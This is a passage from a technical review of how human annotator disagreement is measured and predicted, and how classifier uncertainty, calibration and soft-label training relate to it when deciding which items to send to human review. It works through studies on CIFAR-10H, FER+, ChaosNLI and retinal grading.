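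For routing, it helps to have both a distribution of labels and a separate answer to check it against, as in the chest X-ray data that Hemmer and colleagues used.

### How far a few votes can mislead

Measured disagreement is too low on average when an item has few votes. Suppose 80% of all possible annotators would choose A and 20% would choose B. The chance that two random annotators disagree is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. But three annotators will all give the same label 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of the time, which makes the measured disagreement zero.

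In the other 48% of cases the votes split two to one, and the two-draw measure gives 1 − 4/9 − 1/9 = 0.44. The average over all cases is 0.48 × 0.44 = 0.21, well below the true 0.32. The reason is that the two-draw measure allows the same vote to be drawn twice, and a vote never disagrees with itself. With n votes this happens in 1/n of the draws, so that

average measured disagreement = (1 − 1/n) × true disagreement

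The table applies this to the 80/20 item and adds the average entropy, whose true value is 0.50 nats.

| Votes | Chance that all agree | Average two-draw disagreement (true value 0.32) | Average entropy in nats (true value 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 52% | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 50 | about 0% | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Measured disagreement depends partly on how many votes an item has, which is a problem when that number varies from item to item. In Raghu and colleagues' main retinal set, for example, most images have one to three grades. If two images are equally divisive, the one with three grades will on average show more disagreement than the one with two, and a router trained on these values could learn that difference.

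Multiplying the two-draw measure by n/(n − 1) removes the bias. This is equivalent to requiring the two votes to come from different people, which raised the blurry cat's score from 0.46 to 0.51. The corrected score is right only on average. With three votes, the 80/20 item scores either 0 or 0.67, although its true value is 0.32. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) derives a closely related bias for choices between two options, with a correction that also needs at least two votes.

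Klugmann and Kondermann instead calculate a range of plausible values for the true disagreement, given the votes. If every possible split between two labels is assumed equally likely before voting, the expected disagreement is 0.27 after three matching votes and 0.04 after 50. This method lets a developer distinguish an item that people agree about from one that too few people have labelled.

Entropy is harder to correct. *SENECA* (2026), which proposes a method for small samples, notes that no entropy estimator is unbiased in general. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studies the consequences. Entropy calculated directly from the vote shares is too low by roughly (K − 1)/(2n) nats, where K is the number of labels that people effectively use for the item and n is the number of votes. With three votes and five to ten such labels,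 the shortfall is on the order of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, which is large given that the entropy calculated from three votes cannot exceed 1.10 nats.

Inoshita worked mainly with GoEmotions, about 58,000 texts with 28 emotion labels and an average of 3.4 annotators per text, to estimate how much of a classifier's error is unavoidable because people disagree. If the correct answer is whatever one random annotator says, even a perfect model can do no better than choose the most common label, and it will be wrong whenever that annotator chose a different one. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, estimating this unavoidable error directly from the vote shares gave 25.8%, while a method that corrects for the small number of votes gave 39.1%. The classifier's actual error was 38.8%, so it seemed to have much room for improvement by the first estimate and none by the second.

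Careless labels have the opposite effect, because they make people seem more divided than they are. Adjusting for them reduced the lower estimate to 19.7%. Inoshita considers it safe to claim only that at least about a third of the classifier's error is unavoidable. A developer with three votes per item can therefore say little about how contested any single item is, although a model may still learn from such votes across many items.

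### When crowd workers split and experts don't

Inoshita defines the label distribution as the chance that a random annotator from a particular population, with particular guidelines and context, chooses each label. A different population can have a different distribution for the same item, so even a thousand votes would describe only the kind of people who cast them.

If crowd workers split evenly over whether a photograph shows a crow or a raven, most of them may be guessing, while birdwatchers would look at the shape of the tail and agree. The crowd's votes would suggest that a reviewer has a 50% chance of being right, but a birdwatcher would nearly always be right. Similarly, the specialists in Raghu and colleagues' retinal data agreed with one another more often than other doctors did. Krause and colleagues also found that retina specialists came somewhat closer to the adjudicated grades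 than ophthalmologists did, but the same specialists had produced those grades, so the comparison favoured them.

In the research on parts of speech, experts disagreed among themselves about the same kinds of words as non-experts did, so a linguist would not have resolved "stone lion" either. Crowd workers can also agree on an item that divides experts, if they all rely on the same shortcut or don't know enough to notice the difficulty. A router trained on their votes would leave that item with the classifier.

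A developer who has only crowd votes can check for both problems by asking several of the reviewers to label a sample independently. The sample should include both items the crowd agreed on and items it split on.

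## Does a model's uncertainty show which items people disagree about?

Routing by classifier uncertainty sends the items people disagree about to human review only if the classifier is also unsure about them. Studies of images and text have found only a weak to moderate link between classifier uncertainty and human disagreement.

### Eight models and two sets of images

Singh and Pakrashi tested eight image classifiers: three versions of ResNet, three of EfficientNet and two of MobileNetV3. They fine-tuned pretrained models on CIFAR-10 or FER+ using hard labels, which were the original single labels for CIFAR-10 and the annotators' majority votes for FER+. The models did much better on the photographs than on the faces. The larger MobileNetV3, for example, was right on 95.1% of the CIFAR-10H images and 78.7% of the FER+ test images.

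They then sorted the test images into four groups by whether all the annotators chose the same class and whether all eight models did.

| Annotators | Models | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Unanimous | 3,310 (33.1%) | 815 (22.8%) |
| Unanimous | Divided | 255 (2.6%) | 186 (5.2%) |
| Divided | Unanimous | 5,044 (50.4%) | 1,195 (33.5%) |
| Divided | Divided | 1,391 (13.9%) | 1,376 (38.5%) |

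All eight models gave the same label to half of the CIFAR-10H images and a third of the FER+ images, even though people disagreed about their labels. Singh and Pakrashi worry most about these images. Some routers select items for review based on *model disagreement*, the extent to which several models of similar accuracy give an item different labels. Such a router would send none of these images to reviewers.

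Disagreement among models gives some information about whether people disagree. On FER+, people disagreed about 88% of the faces that the models disagreed about, compared with 59% of the faces on which the models agreed. The figures for CIFAR-10H are 85% and 60%. But if a router deferred every CIFAR-10H image that the models disagreed about, it would defer 16% of all images and catch only 22% of the images that people disagree about, which is not much better than picking images at random. On FER+, it would defer 44% of the faces and catch 54% of those that people disagree about.

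These groups don't reflect how strongly people disagree, so Singh and Pakrashi also calculated rank correlations. A rank correlation compares the order of the images on two measures, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A single model's uncertainty had a correlation with human disagreement of 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropy of all eight models gave 0.36 and 0.57, hardly better than the best single model. The spread of the eight models' labels did worse, at 0.32 and 0.42, partly because it is zero on every image where the models agree.

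Even an excellent predictor would score below 1, because the votes depend partly on chance, so a second group of annotators would not rank the images in exactly the same order as the first.

Suppose a router leaves an image with the classifier if the models' average confidence is above 0.95. The classifier would then keep 84.0% of the images in CIFAR-10H and 49.1% of those in FER+. The models almost never disagree about these images, but people still do. Mean human disagreement, on a scale from 0 (a unanimous vote) to 1 (an even spread over all classes), was 0.057 for the kept images in CIFAR-10H and 0.156 for those in FER+, compared with 0.075 and 0.247 for all images.

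These averages imply that the deferred images scored about 0.17 and 0.33, so the threshold does select images that people disagree about more. But the images left to the classifier would still account for about 64% of the total human disagreement in CIFAR-10H. In FER+ they would account for about 31%, with half the faces deferred.

### How divided is a divided image?

A face gets a score of 0.156 when one annotator out of ten dissents. For a CIFAR-10H image, one dissenting vote in 51 gives 0.04, and two votes for the same wrong class give 0.07. The average image above the threshold therefore has about as much disagreement as one or two dissenting votes would produce, although some images are surely much more contested.

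This matters for the headline figure of 50.4%, because an image counted as divided if a single annotator dissented. If each person has a 1% chance of clicking the wrong label on a clear photograph, the chance that at least one of 51 people does so is

1 − 0.99⁵¹ = 0.40

About 40% of clear images would then count as divided. At 2%, the share would be 64%, which is also the share of CIFAR-10H images that did divide people. A collection with no ambiguous photographs could therefore have produced the same share.

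CIFAR-10H does contain ambiguous photographs, though. Its annotators disagreed with the original label about 5% of the time. If those disagreements were spread randomly across the images, about 93% of images would have at least one. Fewer do, so the disagreements must cluster on particular images. Singh and Pakrashi also found that people's second choices tend to be similar to their first, such as horse for deer or dog for cat, whereas random clicks would be spread over all the classes.

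Far fewer than 50.4% of the images are strongly contested. Collins and colleagues counted 886 images in CIFAR-10H with an entropy of 0.25 or more, whereas one dissenting vote in 51 gives about 0.1 nats. Even if the models had been unanimous on all 886, these would make up only 18% of the 5,044 images in the group. The threshold is debatable, and they also cite an earlier estimate that about 30% of CIFAR-10H images had high disagreement.

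The comparison is also unfair because it sets eight models against 51 people. If one annotator in 51 dissents and we pick eight of the 51 at random, those eight will be unanimous 84% of the time. Even with five dissenters, they will be unanimous about 41% of the time. A fairer test would compare the models with random groups of eight annotators.

The votes do not show that people would ask for expert review of the images in this group, although Singh and Pakrashi describe the images that way. Nobody could ask for a review in the CIFAR-10H task, and the 50 people who chose cat in a vote of 50 to 1 may have had no doubts.

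None of this explains the result on FER+. With at most ten votes per face, a 1% error rate would make only about 10% of clear faces look divided. For 72% of faces to look divided, as they did, people would have to click the wrong expression at least 12% of the time. Most of the disagreement probably comes from ambiguous faces, and the models were still unanimous on 46% of the faces that divided people.

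### Disagreement and mistakes are different things

Of the 5,044 CIFAR-10H images on which people disagreed but the models did not, the models were wrong on 8. Sending these images to human review would therefore prevent very few errors. On FER+, the models were wrong on 103 of the 1,195 faces in the same group, or 9%. A label counts as wrong here if it differs from the annotators' most common choice, which for some faces only a few people chose.

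In FER+, 1,376 faces divided both people and models, and most models got 497 of them (36%) wrong. Those 497 were 83% of the 600 faces that divided people and that most models got wrong. Model disagreement missed nearly half of all the faces that divided people, so it found the models' mistakes on these faces much better than it found human disagreement. Using it to select items for review therefore suits a system meant to reduce errors, provided its reviewers do better than the models on the same faces, but not a system meant to have a person judge every contested item.

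Singh and Pakrashi argue that poor uncertainty estimates matter even when the model's label is right, because a system in use relies on uncertainty when the right answer is unknown and the label can't be checked. This is a good reason for caution when new items differ from the test items. If they are similar, though, 8 errors in 5,044 is fair evidence of the error rate to expect. The argument is stronger for questions without a single right answer, such as whether a face looks sad or contemptuous.

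### Other measures of uncertainty and larger models

A classifier's predicted probabilities are a crude measure of uncertainty, and researchers have proposed many others. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, compared six methods on three sets of images. The methods included running the same network several times with random parts switched off to see how its predictions vary, training several networks and combining their predictions, and adjusting a network's probabilities after training.

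The highest correlation with human disagreement among the six methods was 0.24 on CIFAR-10H and 0.35 on ImageNet-16H, whose images have added visual noise. These are ordinary correlations, so they aren't directly comparable with Singh and Pakrashi's rank correlations. Most of the methods performed similarly, so choosing a more elaborate one gained little. Both correlations were statistically significant but too weak to pick out contested images reliably, so Mendes and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that human and model uncertainty are uncorrelated.

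On CIFAR-N, the relabelled training images that include CIFAR-10N, every method's correlation was about zero. Mendes and colleagues had only four to six labels per image there, too few to measure disagreement well. That should weaken a correlation, but it is hard to see why it would remove it entirely when similar photographs in CIFAR-10H gave 0.2. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

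They also trained networks on soft labels, which raised the correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H and 0.47 on ImageNet-16H. The correlation is therefore weak partly because of the training labels, and developers can strengthen it by changing them.

Larger models do not seem to solve the problem. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that accept both images and text and have 2 to 27 billion parameters. As in ChaosNLI, the task was to decide whether a sentence follows from some evidence, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 225 sentences, the evidence was first a caption and then the photograph it described. The same five people judged both versions and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

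The researchers compared each model's entropy with two measures of human uncertainty: the spread of the five labels and low confidence ratings. The median rank correlation was 0.24 for captions and 0.15 for photographs. Only 54% of the correlations for photographs were statistically significant. With five votes per item and 225 items, chance could easily hide part of a real relationship, so these figures are probably too low. *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (2024), an earlier paper on questions about photographs, similarly found that even the best models struggled to approximate the distribution of human answers, as Riedler and colleagues report.

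Their confidence ratings suggest one reason the link is weak. When all five people agreed about a caption, their average confidence was 5.4 out of 6. When they split three to two, it was still 4.7, so many of them were fairly sure of their answers even when they disagreed. A good measure of a person's or a model's doubt would therefore still miss some of the items that people disagree about.

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, looked at model size in a task closer to real moderation. They used 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all about a German state election. People answered five questions about each post. They mostly agreed on whether a post was political or concerned the election, but much less on whether it was intolerant or what kind of entertainment it offered. Ruiz and colleagues ran each model five times on every post and compared its share of "yes"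 answers with the share of people who said yes.

On the intolerance question, the average squared gap between the two shares was 0.20 for the largest Qwen 2.5 VL model (72 billion parameters) and 0.12 for the 7-billion version. In the Gemma 3 family, it was 0.31 for the largest model and 0.17 for the middle one. The large Qwen model was much better on the questions that people agreed about, and it came closest to the human answers on both entertainment questions. The evidence shows that size alone is not enough, but not that larger models are generally worse at this. Ruiz and colleagues suspect that training models to follow instructions makes them more confident, but they did not test this. Neither they nor Riedler and colleagues included the largest commercial models.

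### Why hard labels make classifiers confident

During training, a program adjusts the classifier to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how bad its predictions are. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For an item with a hard label, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label. Take the blurry photograph that seven people called a cat, two a dog and one a deer, with the hard label cat:

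loss = −ln q(cat)

If the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36. At 0.98 the loss is 0.02, and it keeps shrinking as the probability approaches 1. The three people who saw another animal have no effect on the loss.

With a soft label, the loss includes every class, weighted by its share of the votes:

loss = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Cross-entropy against the human label distribution is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal that distribution. If the labels are split 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a prediction that matches them has a loss of 0.80, while an overconfident prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a loss of 1.40.

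A classifier gives each class a raw score, then converts the scores to probabilities. With two classes, a 4-point lead in raw score gives the leading class 98%, and a 10-point lead gives it 99.995%. No finite lead gives 100%, so once a network classifies all its training items correctly, further training can always lower the loss by making the leads larger. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) credits this result to Soudry and colleagues and describes severe overconfidence as the consequence.

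The CIFAR-10 classifiers in *ADS-C* (2026) had a median confidence above 99.999%. The leading class's logit was less than one point above the next on only 2.4% of images, and confidence on those images was at most 73%. A router that selects low-confidence images therefore has few to choose from.

Hard labels would not always have this effect. If a training set contained many similar blurry photographs, each labelled by one random annotator, about 30% of them would have a label other than cat. The best single prediction for all of them would then be 0.7 for cat. But a majority vote removes most of those minority labels, and a large network can memorize each training photograph's label. Peterson and colleagues point out that the most common label is an ideal training target only if nobody would ever choose another one.

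Singh and Pakrashi also expect models trained on hard labels to be confident and to agree with one another. They note that the link between model uncertainty and human disagreement was stronger on FER+, where the training labels came from several people's votes, than on CIFAR-10. The votes may not explain the difference, because a majority label still leaves out dissent. FER+ also has more disagreement to detect, and models make more mistakes on it. The study can't separate these explanations.

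### Calibration when people disagree

Developers often respond to overconfidence by calibrating the classifier. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers usually group predictions by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The weighted average of the gaps is the *expected calibration error*, where 0 is best.

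*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) argues against using the majority label as the correct answer when measuring calibration. A predictor that always gives the exact label distribution would give the blurry photograph 0.7 for cat, and this would count as right because the majority label is cat. The same would happen on every other photograph with a seven-to-three split. The predictor would be right 100% of the time with 70% confidence, a calibration error of 0.30 on these photographs. It could reduce this error only by giving the majority label a higher probability than the share of people who chose it.

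They demonstrated this on about 1,500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. The perfect predictor had a calibration error of 0.25, while RoBERTa, an ordinary language model they had trained for the task, had 0.14, so the worse model looks better by this measure. The pairs were selected for disagreement among earlier annotators, so the effect would be smaller on everyday data.

Baan and colleagues then applied *temperature scaling*, a common correction that divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the predictions less confident. They also measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the label distribution for each pair, as half the sum of the absolute differences. For the blurry photograph and a classifier that gives cat 0.98 and dog and deer 0.01 each, this distance is (0.28 + 0.19 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.28. Temperature scaling reduced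 RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced its average distance only from 0.26 to 0.22. Its predictions had been more certain than people's votes. After scaling, they were less certain on average, and fewer of them matched the votes closely.

Temperature scaling also does little to improve a router's choice of items to defer. With two classes, it doesn't change how the items rank by confidence, so a router that defers the hundred least confident items picks the same hundred as before.

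Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found that temperature scaling based on majority labels can even worsen calibration against individual annotators' labels. They simulated a group of items for which 70% of annotators would choose one class and 30% another. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error against the majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%. But the error against a randomly chosen annotator's label rose from 6.26% to 9.64%, because the best temperature for the majority labels was below 1 and made the model more confident.

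For a real classifier on CIFAR-10H, the fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with label distributions, so the usual method of fitting to majority labels corrected only part of the overconfidence. Using one randomly chosen annotator's label per item worked as well as using the full distribution, so developers who have kept the individual votes can easily make this improvement. Unlike Baan and colleagues, Tao and colleagues keep the expected calibration error and change only the labels. A perfect predictor does well under their version because its 70% confidence that the blurry photograph shows a cat matches how often a random annotator calls it a cat.

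When each item has one answer, the majority label remains a reasonable standard, though an outside fact is better. Suppose annotators disagree about a set of blurry photographs, 98% of which show cats. A classifier that assigns "cat" a 98% probability for each photograph is well calibrated to what the photographs show, even though its confidence doesn't match the annotators' votes. Baan and colleagues also acknowledge that votes may include careless answers and that one distribution can combine groups with different views.

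A developer who calibrates a classifier against majority labels and sets a confidence threshold of 0.95 can expect it to match the majority label on at least 95% of the items it doesn't send to human review. But on some of those items, only six out of ten people may have chosen the majority label.

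## How can a model learn to predict human disagreement on a new item?

Votes on past items help a router only if a model can use them to predict how people would vote on a new item. Developers can train a classifier on soft labels and measure the spread of its predicted probabilities, or train a model to output a disagreement score without predicting the votes for each class.

### Training a classifier on soft labels

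With soft labels, the cross-entropy loss weights each class i by pᵢ, the share of annotators who chose it. Each training step changes the raw score for that class in proportion to pᵢ − qᵢ, where qᵢ is the probability the classifier gives it. Suppose the classifier gives the blurry photograph 0.98 for cat and 0.01 each for dog and deer, while the votes split 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The step lowers the score for cat (0.7 − 0.98 = −0.28) and raises the scores for dog (+0.19) and deer (+0.09). With the hard label cat, the same step would raise the cat score slightly (+0.02). Over many photographs, the network can learn that features such as blur are associated with divided votes, and then make less certain predictions for new photographs with those features.

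Much current work on this method builds on Peterson and colleagues, who trained eight types of image network on CIFAR-10H, once with soft labels and once with hard labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a harder test that used photographs of related things, such as zebras for the class "horse", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The soft-label networks' second guesses also matched people's second choices about 5% better.

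Peterson and colleagues found that networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right. A router that defers low-confidence items should therefore catch more mistakes with such a network, although they did not build such a router.

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested whether the spread of the predictions follows human disagreement. They used ChaosNLI, 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to cover the full range of disagreement, and POPQUORN, 3,700 texts each rated for politeness by about seven people. A fixed, pretrained network turned each item into a list of numbers, and they trained only a small classifier on those numbers.

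They measured the distance between predictions and votes with the *KL divergence*, which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the label distribution. It is zero for a perfect match and about 0.6 for the overconfident prediction above. Soft labels reduced it by 32% on the photographs (from 0.596 to 0.406), 13% on ChaosNLI (from 0.367 to 0.319) and 16% on POPQUORN (from 0.430 to 0.361). The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but its own figures average about 20%.

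The correlation between the classifier's entropy and the annotators' entropy rose from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs and from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI. Accuracy improved on ChaosNLI and did not change significantly on the other two datasets. Soft labels therefore improved the ranking of items by disagreement without reducing accuracy, but a correlation of 0.28 is still too weak to identify contested sentence pairs reliably.

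### Does it matter whose doubt the labels contain?

Soft labels might help only because they make a classifier less confident in general. *Label smoothing* has that effect without any extra annotators. It takes a share α of the probability away from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all classes. With three classes and α = 0.3, the chosen class gets 0.8 and each of the others gets 0.1. Every item's label is smoothed by the same amount, whether or not annotators disagreed about it.

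*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compared the two methods on ChaosNLI. Kohli trained versions of the language model DeBERTa on 2,179 sentence pairs, using hard labels, soft labels or one of five strengths of smoothing, then tested each version on 467 other pairs. The table gives the correlation between model entropy and human entropy, followed by the KL divergence for the least, moderately and most contested thirds of the test pairs.

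| Training labels | Correlation with human entropy | KL, least contested third | KL, middle third | KL, most contested third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.487 | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.460 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.446 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Soft | 0.643 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Smoothing brought the predictions closer to the votes on average, but no smoothing strength ranked the pairs noticeably better than hard labels did. The five correlations ranged from 0.446 to 0.489. Heavy smoothing came closer to the votes than soft labels did on the most contested pairs, where the votes are nearly even, but it more than doubled the distance on the least contested pairs. Temperature scaling the smoothed models raised the best correlation only to 0.494. Smoothing adds the same uncertainty to every item, so it doesn't help a router identify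 the items people disagree about.

The same annotators supplied the soft-label model's training and test votes, which could have given it an unfair advantage. Kohli therefore trained new models on the votes of 80 annotators and tested them against the votes of the other 20. The correlation was 0.577 with soft labels, 0.425 with hard labels and at most 0.417 with smoothing. The gap was larger for RoBERTa, a second language model, with 0.615 for soft labels and at most 0.366 for smoothing.

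Even Kohli's hard-label model had a higher correlation on ChaosNLI than Singh and colleagues' soft-label classifier. Kohli fine-tuned a whole language model that had already learned from large collections of similar sentence pairs, while Singh and colleagues trained only a small classifier. The test pairs also differed, but the gap suggests that the choice of network can matter as much as the labels.

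### How many annotators does each training item need?

Kohli also repeated the soft-label training with random samples of 3 to 100 votes per pair. The table gives the improvement over hard labels at each sample size, as a percentage of the improvement with 100-vote soft labels.

| Votes per training item | KL divergence | Share of improvement | Correlation with human entropy | Share of improvement |
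|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

About ten votes per item are enough to match the distribution nearly as well as 100 do, but ranking items by disagreement takes about 20 to 50. The KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular class, which can be estimated well from a few votes. Entropy depends more on the smaller classes. For example, if 10% of all annotators would choose contradiction, a sample of three votes will usually not include that label.

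The improvement levels off at these thresholds, but a model can be useful with fewer votes. Soft labels from just three votes gave a better ranking than the majority label did. Going from 10 votes to 50 costs five times as much and raises the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. Labeling more items might be a better use of the money, but Kohli kept the number of items fixed and so did not test this. The experiment also makes small budgets look better than they are, because Kohli always used all 100 votes on a separate set of pairs to decide when to stop training.

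The trained model can also reduce the number of votes needed on new items. In ChaosNLI, the entropy of three votes had a correlation of 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, and the entropy of ten votes had a correlation of 0.74. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.65, so they rank new pairs by disagreement better than three votes per pair would, but not as well as ten.

Kohli found a similar pattern in DICES-990, a set of 990 conversations that many people rated as safe or unsafe. Three votes gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence but only 62% of the improvement in correlation. Twenty votes gave 97% and 90%. The two datasets differ in many ways, so the exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other tasks, such as one with 28 emotions.

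A developer with few votes per item can improve the soft labels slightly by adding a fraction of a vote to every class. Like label smoothing, this adds the same uncertainty to every item. On ChaosNLI, adding a third of a vote to each class made the KL divergence with ten votes per item almost equal to that with 100, but did not significantly improve the ranking.

### Other ways to use the votes

Developers can also train on votes without putting a distribution into the loss. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, drew one vote at random for each image before every pass through the data and used it as an ordinary hard label. On one pass the blurry photograph might be a cat, and on the next a dog. For the prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the average loss over many draws is

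0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 4.61 + 0.1 × 4.61 = 1.40

which is the same as the soft-label loss. The two methods therefore aim at the same predictions, but the random draws make the training steps noisier. The extra noise, measured as the average squared size of the push on the raw scores, is 1 − Σ pᵢ². That is exactly the chance that two draws from the votes differ, or 0.46 for this photograph. Images with unanimous votes add no noise.

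With the full label distributions of CIFAR-10H, random draws and soft labels performed almost identically, with rank correlations between model entropy and human entropy of 0.395 and 0.391. The correlation was 0.290 with majority labels and 0.212 with label smoothing, so spreading uncertainty evenly across the classes made the ranking worse here than using majority labels alone.

With 5 to 50 votes per image, training on randomly drawn single votes did better than training on soft labels in every comparison. At five votes, the loss against the full distribution was 0.560 with random draws and 0.586 with soft labels. But Gheibi and Ghazizadeh ran each comparison only five times, and none of the differences is significant after correction for 12 comparisons. The soft-label loss also rose from 0.539 with 25 votes to 0.563 with 50. More votes should not increase the loss, so differences between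 training runs are about as large as the benefit. The safer conclusion is that developers who have individual votes can use ordinary training software and do no worse than with soft labels.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also gave each image the label distribution of another, randomly chosen image, and accuracy fell to 12%. Because this also gave most images the wrong majority label, the drop is limited evidence that the dissenting votes matter. Swapping distributions only between images with the same majority label would have tested whether they do.

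*Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Wright and Augenstein, 2022) compared plain vote shares with several other ways to turn votes into soft labels on four language tasks. No single method was best on all four, and combining several gave the most consistent results. One alternative, the softmax, exponentiates each class's vote count and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Applied to the raw counts of seven, two and one, with no votes for the other seven classes, it gives cat 98%, so most of the disagreement disappears. Other methods estimate each annotator's reliability and use the probability that each class is the true one. These worked well for detecting toxic comments, but Wright and Augenstein scored the classifiers against a single correct label. Kohli warns that methods which assume one true label remove the disagreement,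 so vote shares are the better default for a router that has to predict it.

### Predicting the disagreement score directly

A classifier trained on soft labels can overestimate disagreement when the annotators had information that the classifier lacks. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have identical retinal photographs. Doctors also know the patients' histories, and they all give the first group grade 1 and the second group grade 3. The doctors agree about every patient. But a classifier that receives only the photograph learns to predict each grade with probability 0.5, which looks like the greatest possible disagreement between two grades.

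Raghu and colleagues proved that this bias is general. Let o be everything that doctors know about a patient, x the part that the model receives, and p(o) the label distribution for that patient. U is a measure of spread, such as the chance that two draws differ. An ideal classifier and an ideal direct predictor then give:

classifier: U(average of p(o) over patients who share x)

direct predictor: average of U(p(o)) over patients who share x

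The direct predictor's estimate is right on average. The classifier's estimate is too high whenever patients with the same x have different label distributions, because U is concave, so a mixture of distributions has at least as much spread as its parts have on average. For the two-draw measure, the excess is the sum over grades of the variance in each grade's share among patients with the same x. In the example, the share for grade 1 is 1 for half the patients and 0 for the others, a variance of 0.25. Grade 3 adds another 0.25, so the classifier gives 0.5 when the true disagreement is 0.

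Their own worked example uses numbers instead of patients. Half the numbers come from a bell curve centred on −1 and half from one centred on +1, both with a variance of 1. Annotators see a number and say which curve it came from, choosing each curve with the probability that it is the true source. About 98% of them choose the right-hand curve at +2 and the left-hand curve at −2, so two annotators disagree only 4% of the time at either number. Near zero, the annotators split evenly.

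The model receives only each number's absolute value. An input of 2 is equally likely to have been +2 or −2, so a classifier predicts 0.5 for each curve. It makes the same prediction for every other value, so its spread is always 0.5 and cannot rank the numbers by disagreement. A direct predictor of disagreement cannot predict which curve the annotators would choose either, but it learns that they rarely disagree about +2 or −2 and correctly gives 0.04. For an absolute value of 0.5, it correctly gives 0.39.

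The advantage depends on what information the annotators have that the model lacks. If they have the same information, the two ideal estimates are equal, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. The proof also assumes that the true label distributions are available. Measured disagreement is too low when items have few votes, so a direct predictor trained on uncorrected scores also learns values that are too low. But vote shares are right on average even when an item has only one vote, so a classifier can learn from single-vote items, which are useless to a direct predictor.

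Direct prediction can also work better where the theorem does not apply. Raghu and colleagues blurred CIFAR-10 images by different amounts and simulated three labels for each, with more mistakes on blurrier images. The direct predictor had an AUC of 85.3% for finding images with conflicting labels, compared with 79.1% for the classifier, although no information was hidden from either. A model only needs to detect blur to predict disagreement here, which may be easier than learning the probabilities of ten classes.

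### The retinal results

Raghu and colleagues first trained a network to predict doctors' grades for the retinal photographs. They then trained small networks on its internal features, using only images with more than one grade. Some of these networks predicted the distribution of grades, while others predicted whether disagreement was high or low. On the two-draw measure, disagreement above 0.3 counted as high, so an image with two or three grades counted as high if even one doctor dissented.

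The table compares the best classifier with the best direct predictor on each test. The AUC here is the chance that a disputed image gets a higher score than an undisputed one.

| Test | Classifier | Direct predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors disagree with one another (AUC) | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| Doctors' majority grade differs from the adjudicated grade (AUC) | 79.0% | 81.0% |
| The same, where the majority found no disease (AUC) | 81.3% | 84.6% |
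| Doctors and adjudicators differ on whether to refer the patient (AUC) | 85.5% | 86.2% |

The third row may matter most to a clinic, because these are patients whom most doctors would have considered healthy. The differences are small, and the results have no margins of error, but every direct predictor did better than every classifier on all the adjudicated tests. The tests use the same images, and the models share most of their training data, so this consistency is weaker evidence than it would be if the tests were independent experiments.

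Training details mattered as much as the choice of method. Retraining the classifier's last layers on images with several grades each, along with temperature scaling, raised its AUC for predicting disagreement among doctors from 73.4% to 76.6%. Direct prediction then added about half that gain. Training the direct predictor on a graded target instead of a high-or-low label reduced its AUC to 76.3%, slightly below the classifier's. Predicting the exact score as a number also performed poorly in early experiments.

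Raghu and colleagues then ranked the images by the average distance between individual doctors' grades and the adjudicated grade. To see how many doctors it would take to match the models' rankings, they drew a few doctors' grades at random for each image and ranked the images again the same way. The direct predictors did about as well as five doctors, and the classifiers about as well as four. With distance measured in grades, the best direct predictor had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the full ranking, and the best classifier had 0.66.

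This comparison favours the doctors. Their ranking uses the adjudicated grade, which no clinic would have for a new patient, and the drawn grades also contribute to the full ranking used for scoring. The models had only the photograph. But the result concerns finding difficult images, so it does not mean that the model diagnoses patients as well as five doctors.

### A later comparison on offensive language

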